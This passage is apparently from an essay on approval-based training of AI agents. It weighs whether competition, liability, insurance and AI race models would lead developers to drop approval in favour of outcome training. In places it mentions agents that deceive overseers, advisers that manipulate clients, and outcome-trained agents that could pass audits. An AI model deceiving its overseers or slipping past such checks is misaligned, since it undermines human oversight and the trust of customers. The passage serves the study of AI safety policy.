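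Such a system would probably lose much less ability than a MONA agent. It would also not count as an approval-bounded design, because many of its actions would still be selected for their results. Approval would be one of several considerations, and Byrnes notes that Alex may still carry out the deception if other motives outweigh his pride. The imagined overseer would also have to recognise a dishonest plan from the system's own description of it, which is hard if the dishonesty lies in a technical detail that the real overseer would not understand.

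## Whether competition would make developers abandon approval

A common argument is that competition will force a developer to switch to outcome training if its approval-bounded agent is safer than its rivals' agents but costs more or does slightly worse work. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, reports the same objection from people in the industry, who warn that a company that slows its research may lose its commercial lead to a rival.

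The argument depends on four claims: outcome-trained agents do more useful work per dollar, they keep this advantage long enough to matter, customers notice differences in price and quality but not in safety, and no law or agreement removes the advantage. If each claim had an independent 80% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. The claims aren't independent, though, because a large difference in cost also makes it harder to agree on a rule.

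### Tools, agents and services

An older debate about "tool AI" covers much of the first claim. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term in 2011, using Google Maps as his example. The program scores the possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would choose the route the same way and then drive the car.

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people won't be content with tools for long. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, speeding up a trading program can at most double the speed of trading. In chess played with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and the program checked for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves that programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

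Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to think and which experiments to run. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, but it became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it try positions that human players had never reached. With enough data and training, an agent should also never do worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only give advice.

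Only part of this applies to approval. The argument about speed applies when people have to act while the system is running, so it counts against requiring approval during use. But an agent trained with MONA can work alone once training ends. It can also choose which file to read or how long to think, and it still learns from its own attempts. However, it can't learn as AlphaGo did from self-play, by crediting earlier actions for later results. Gwern's proof is also about how well a system does on its measured objective, which may differ from what a customer wants, as with the billing program's tests.

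In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that a single general agent has much to offer. He argues that people want AI systems to drive cars, design spacecraft and prove theorems, and that none of these tasks needs every skill. Developers can build the systems from separate parts, test each part and have competing systems check one another.

Drexler agrees with Gwern that competition will push people to hand over fast, tactical decisions to AI systems, such as guiding a missile or trading shares. He thinks strategic decisions are different because they are less urgent and their criteria are often unclear. American nuclear strategy, for example, provides for a very fast response, but planners have revised it over decades. A system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, and a hurried person can still pick from a short list. In design work, Drexler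 considers human oversight part of what the customer is paying for, because the designer has to find out what people want.

This is a good reply to the claim that companies must give up control of their most important decisions, but a weaker defence of approval. Most of the 200 actions in the billing repair are tactical, and a manager could choose the repair plan without judging any of the searches or edits that follow. Drexler's services could also all learn from outcomes. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies are currently trying to build agents because it makes business sense and users want them.

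Outcome-trained agents probably do more per dollar on programming tasks with good tests. This is much less clear for merger advice or year-long research, where developers have no reliable, easily measured outcome to train on. Approval isn't common today, but that doesn't show that competition has made it unviable, since even the team behind MONA doesn't recommend the method for current agents. Gwern concludes that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, "but the pressure will always be there."

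### Whether the gap would last

Gwern thinks the gap between tools and agents will probably grow as computers improve and tasks become harder and more valuable. The relative delay from approval in use also grows as agents get faster. If the agent takes 33 minutes to repair a fault and a reviewer spends eight minutes on the riskiest actions, review adds 24% to the time. If a new agent works ten times as fast, the same eight minutes add 242%. A developer could avoid this by using an AI overseer that speeds up along with the agent.

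Approval could also require less supervision per agent as more people use a system. Drexler observes that makers of self-driving cars combine the experience of the whole fleet. If an agent needs human advice whenever it first meets a common situation, supervising one that learns alone might be intolerable, but if many agents share what they learn, each could need only a little supervision.

Suppose overseers have to judge 50,000 kinds of situation once each, at $5 a judgement. This costs $250,000, or 25 cents a repair if the fleet makes a million repairs. A company that trains its own agent might meet 5,000 of those situations in 1,000 repairs and pay $25 a repair. The saving depends on new situations becoming rare, which may not happen if customers keep changing their programs. It also favours large developers, which can spread the cost over more customers.

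Developers also have commercial reasons to make AI systems' work easier to judge. In an essay on automating AI alignment research, Joe Carlsmith (2025) points out that the difficulty of judging this work could also hold back automation in other sciences and in AI development itself, so he expects many people to work on the problem. But he cautions that solutions good enough for other fields may not be good enough for safety, because mistakes in those fields may matter less. He adds that some alignment research is harder to judge than ordinary science, because people can assess it only by thinking about it, and that if AI progress is very fast, the solutions may come too late.

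In an earlier example, a training attempt cost $2.05 with outcome rewards and $4 with approval. If better tools halved the price of each judgement, the approval attempt would cost $3, or 46% more than the outcome-based one. The gap would close completely only if judging all 200 actions cost no more than a single test, or if the agent learned from fewer attempts. The developer of the outcome-trained agent could also use the new tools to score finished work more accurately, so cheaper judgement would lower the price of approval more reliably than it would close the gap in quality.

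### What customers can see

Suppose an outcome-trained agent charges $2 a repair and does $1,000 of unexpected damage in one of every 1,000 repairs. An approval-bounded agent charges $2.60 but does this damage in one of every 10,000. Including the expected damage, a repair costs $3 with the first agent and $2.70 with the second. A customer who knew these figures and had to pay for the damage would choose the approval-bounded agent.

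A customer who buys 500 repairs probably won't find out which agent is safer. The chance of seeing no damage is about 61% with the cheaper agent and 95% with the safer one, so many customers of either would notice only the 60-cent difference in price. A developer with a million repairs to study would see about 1,000 failures with the cheaper agent and 100 with the safer one. An insurer with similar records could charge $1 a repair to cover the first and 10 cents to cover the second, so that the total price would reflect the difference in safety.

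Insurance works well only if the damage happens often enough to be counted and somebody can trace it to the agent. Records of past failures can't show how likely a disaster is if it has never happened, so customers would need evidence about how the developer trained the system. Carlsmith distinguishes judging a piece of work from judging the process that produced it. People judge their colleagues' work both ways, because they usually know something about whether a colleague is trying to do honest work. An outside auditor could give customers some of the same evidence about an AI system.

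Competition could also favour systems that are worse for their customers. Drexler warns that if developers succeed by maximising demand for a system's advice, the most appealing advice will often be harmful, much as false news stories can attract the most attention. Approval does not protect customers if they are the overseers and reward whatever pleases them.

For advice, Drexler suggests rewarding the result expected if the client follows the plan, rather than the actual result. Suppose a plan is worth $10 million to a client who follows it. If training rewards actual results, the adviser gains by making the client more likely to accept, since raising the chance from 50% to 90% raises the expected result from $5 million to $9 million. Under Drexler's target, the score is $10 million whatever the chance of acceptance, so the adviser gains nothing by manipulating the client. This removes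 one of the dangers that approval is meant to prevent while still basing the score on results, though customers might prefer the more flattering adviser.

### When the developer has enough to lose

A developer may keep approval even if customers won't pay extra for it, because an accident could cost the developer money. Suppose approval adds 15%, or $1.5 billion, to the developer's yearly spending of $10 billion and lowers the chance of an accident that year by five percentage points. If an accident would cost the developer $20 billion, approval saves $1 billion on average, which is less than it costs, so the developer drops it. If the law makes the developer liable for more of the harm and its loss doubles to $40 billion, approval saves $2 billion on average and the developer keeps it.

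In general, approval pays for itself when *qL* > *tC*, where *q* is the reduction in the chance of an accident, *L* is the developer's loss from an accident, *t* is the tax rate and *C* is the developer's spending. With the other figures unchanged, the developer breaks even when the loss is $30 billion. If the loss were $20 billion, it would break even if the tax fell to 10% or if approval lowered the chance of an accident by 7.5 percentage points.

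The total harm might be much greater than the developer's loss. If the accident did $100 billion of damage in total, approval would save $5 billion on average and cost $1.5 billion. A developer that bears only $20 billion of the damage would still drop approval.

Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. If a company worth $25 billion caused a $40 billion loss, it couldn't pay the full amount. Approval therefore saves its owners at most $1.25 billion, which is less than it costs, and they would drop it even if the law made the company liable for the whole loss. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers were willing to cover all of it. The decision also depends on how much approval lowers the chance of an accident, which nobody knows well. If managers believe the reduction is two percentage points instead of five, the loss has to reach $75 billion before they keep approval.

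Competition can make dropping approval profitable even for a developer that would bear the $40 billion loss. Suppose dropping approval would bring in another $1 billion of profit from rivals' customers, raising the developer's total gain to $2.5 billion. That exceeds the $2 billion it would lose through the higher risk. But if every rival also drops approval, nobody gains any customers, and each developer is $500 million worse off than if all had kept it.

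### Leads, enmity and risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a more extreme form of this problem, in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its system then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

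When the teams know each other's capabilities, the leader can set its safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity *e*, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just under 0.3, which makes winning worth just under 0.3. If it stays behind, the leader succeeds 60% of the time, and each success is worth 0.5 to the second team, for an expected payoff of 0.3. The second team therefore gains nothing by taking the extra risk. If the leader had chosen 0.7, the second team could have won with a safety level of almost 0.4, for a payoff of almost 0.4, which is better than the 0.35 it would get by staying behind.

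The lead lets a team take more safety precautions without falling behind, and it allows more of them when rivals mind losing less. With maximum enmity, the same lead would allow a safety level of only 0.3. The risk also rises with the number of teams. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is at its maximum, and teams know each other's capabilities, two teams cause a disaster 67% of the time and five teams 83% of the time. Halving the enmity between two teams lowers the risk to 42%.

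The race is safest when the teams know nothing about anyone's capabilities, including their own. Two teams with maximum enmity then cause a disaster 50% of the time instead of 67%. When capabilities are public, the leader takes the greatest risks if a rival is close behind. This suggests that public rankings of AI systems could make developers less willing to use approval, although rankings also help customers and regulators.

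The model leaves out customers, liability and any prize for coming second, all of which would matter to a company. It also has only one winner, whereas a developer of billing agents can lose its lead one year and regain it the next. The result still shows why a disadvantage from approval that a clear leader could easily accept might be too large for two developers that are almost level.

### When a promise would be enough

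In a recent game, a company that takes risks can also hurt itself. In the version described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), companies choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 and an unsafe one by 1.5. From the fifth round on, the race has a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The company in front wins a prize, but unsafe choices raise the chance of a setback that wipes out everything the company has earned.

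*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives the average payoffs when each of two companies sticks to one choice in every round. The table uses these payoffs to show results for several probabilities that a company that always chooses unsafe development suffers a setback.

| Chance of a setback | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
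|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 30% | 59 | 47.6 | 85.1 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 95% | 59 | 3.4 | 6.1 | 5.4 |

With a 30% chance of a setback, both companies do better if both are safe, but each gains by switching to unsafe development, so they need an agreement with penalties. With a 60% chance, a company does best by matching what it expects its rival to do. If it expects the rival to be safe, it earns 59 by being safe and 48.6 by being unsafe, so a believable promise might be enough to keep both safe. Being safe becomes the better response to a safe rival at a 51.5% chance of a setback, and above about 92% it is better whatever the rival does.

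Liability could have a similar effect on approval. Even if it doesn't make approval worthwhile for a company acting alone, it may do so for a company that trusts its rivals to keep approval too. Companies might then keep an agreement that would otherwise need enforcement. In this game, however, a setback hurts only the company that took the risk. Many AI accidents would also hurt other people, so each company would have less reason to be careful.

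### The cost of falling behind by a month

Gan, an economist, models a race among three companies that begins when AI systems can automate machine learning engineering and ends when they surpass human scientists in every field. Each company puts half of its computing power into making its systems more capable and takes 18 months to finish. In the model, the chance of a catastrophe that destroys every company's stake over this period is 75%, a figure Gan took from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also tried 25%. He presents these figures as illustrations, not estimates.

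Arriving first helps a company win a commercial prize but doesn't guarantee it. A company that is a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three when all three are level. Each month of delay costs a company that is level with its rivals about 0.25% of its expected payoff because the money comes later, and another 2.5% because it is less likely to win. A catastrophe would destroy this payoff, so the company also has a selfish reason to lower the risk of one.

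Gan's formulas give a rough idea of how much extra computing cost a company might accept, although his model doesn't include approval. The table assumes that one company uses approval throughout its capability research, and that its rivals neither use it nor react. It shows the results if approval multiplies the computing cost of that research by 1.15, 2 or 6. The last column gives the share of the danger from its own systems that approval must remove for the company to break even.

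| Cost of research with approval | Delay | Chance of winning the prize | Danger approval must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.15 times | 0.8 months | 32% | 5% |
| 2 times | 4.1 months | 27% | 24% |
| 6 times | 11.4 months | 17% | 65% |

The delays are fairly short because, in the model, doubling the computing power used for research makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. If approval made agents much safer, even a selfish company would accept a 15% tax, and perhaps a doubling of its costs. These figures leave out the safety research the company could do during the extra months, which would make approval even more attractive. The last column changes little if the starting risk is 25%, because Gan then also gives the companies less reason to race.

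If a company's managers thought the danger was a tenth as large as in the 75% case, but wanted the prize just as much, approval would have to remove about half of the danger to justify the 15% tax. Even removing all of it wouldn't justify doubling the cost. Gan also set how much arriving early mattered so that the companies in the model would race at the speed he had assumed. The table therefore can't show how much real companies would pay, but it suggests that their beliefs about the danger may matter more than whether the tax is 15% or 30%.

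A company that doubles its research costs alone loses about 11% of its expected payoff, before counting any gain in safety. If all three companies double their costs, each still has a one in three chance of winning, and the delay reduces each one's expected payoff by only about 1%.

### What a common rule would have to cover

Gan mainly compares companies that race with companies under a common rule that limits how much computing power each puts into capability research. The rule that is best for the companies together extends the 18 months to 69 and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%. If only one company slows down that much, its rivals cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%. That drop is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. A voluntary promise to follow the rule wouldn't hold in the model, because each company would gain by speeding up again.

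The number of companies also matters. In the main version of Gan's model, two companies put 11% of their computing power into capability research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%, the most the model allows. A rule that covers only some developers would therefore leave strong pressure on the rest.

On September 29, 2026, the US president signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. According to Gan, each company is expected to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator and an independent board committee. These measures cost money, so the companies have said that they will accept some expense for safety when their main rivals do the same. But the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on the speed of development. It also does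 not require approval-based training, so it is weak evidence about whether a company would keep paying for approval year after year.

In Gan's model, better safety work would lower the risk without ending the race. If every company used 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, the risk would fall from 75% to about 54%. It would fall further if the companies didn't also raise the share they use for capability research to 75%. With the same share for safety and a common rule on research, the risk would be about 4%. Companies that had to use approval might likewise treat the improvement in safety as a reason to go faster.

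The accord could still help customers tell safe systems from unsafe ones, since auditors can examine things that customers never see. However, it doesn't require companies to publish their audit results. It leaves open the possibility that governments may later turn the four steps into law. That would make the audits binding, but an outcome-trained agent could still pass them.

Gan finds one other way to stop the race: having every company publish its capability findings immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each would bear all the danger its research added. Rivals could no longer use a secret, faster method to overtake a developer that kept approval. In practice, companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

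Developers could instead agree on a standard for approval-based training. The accord already has the companies meet regularly to set safety standards, and Gan notes that this may raise antitrust concerns. He thinks the law could treat standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though he doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless.

Such a standard would also be hard to check. A company that secretly returned to outcome training would gain an advantage over companies that complied, and its finished agent might look no different. Inspectors would have to examine the training records and confirm that overseers gave their judgements before seeing the results, and that no AI overseer had learned from the agent's latest results.
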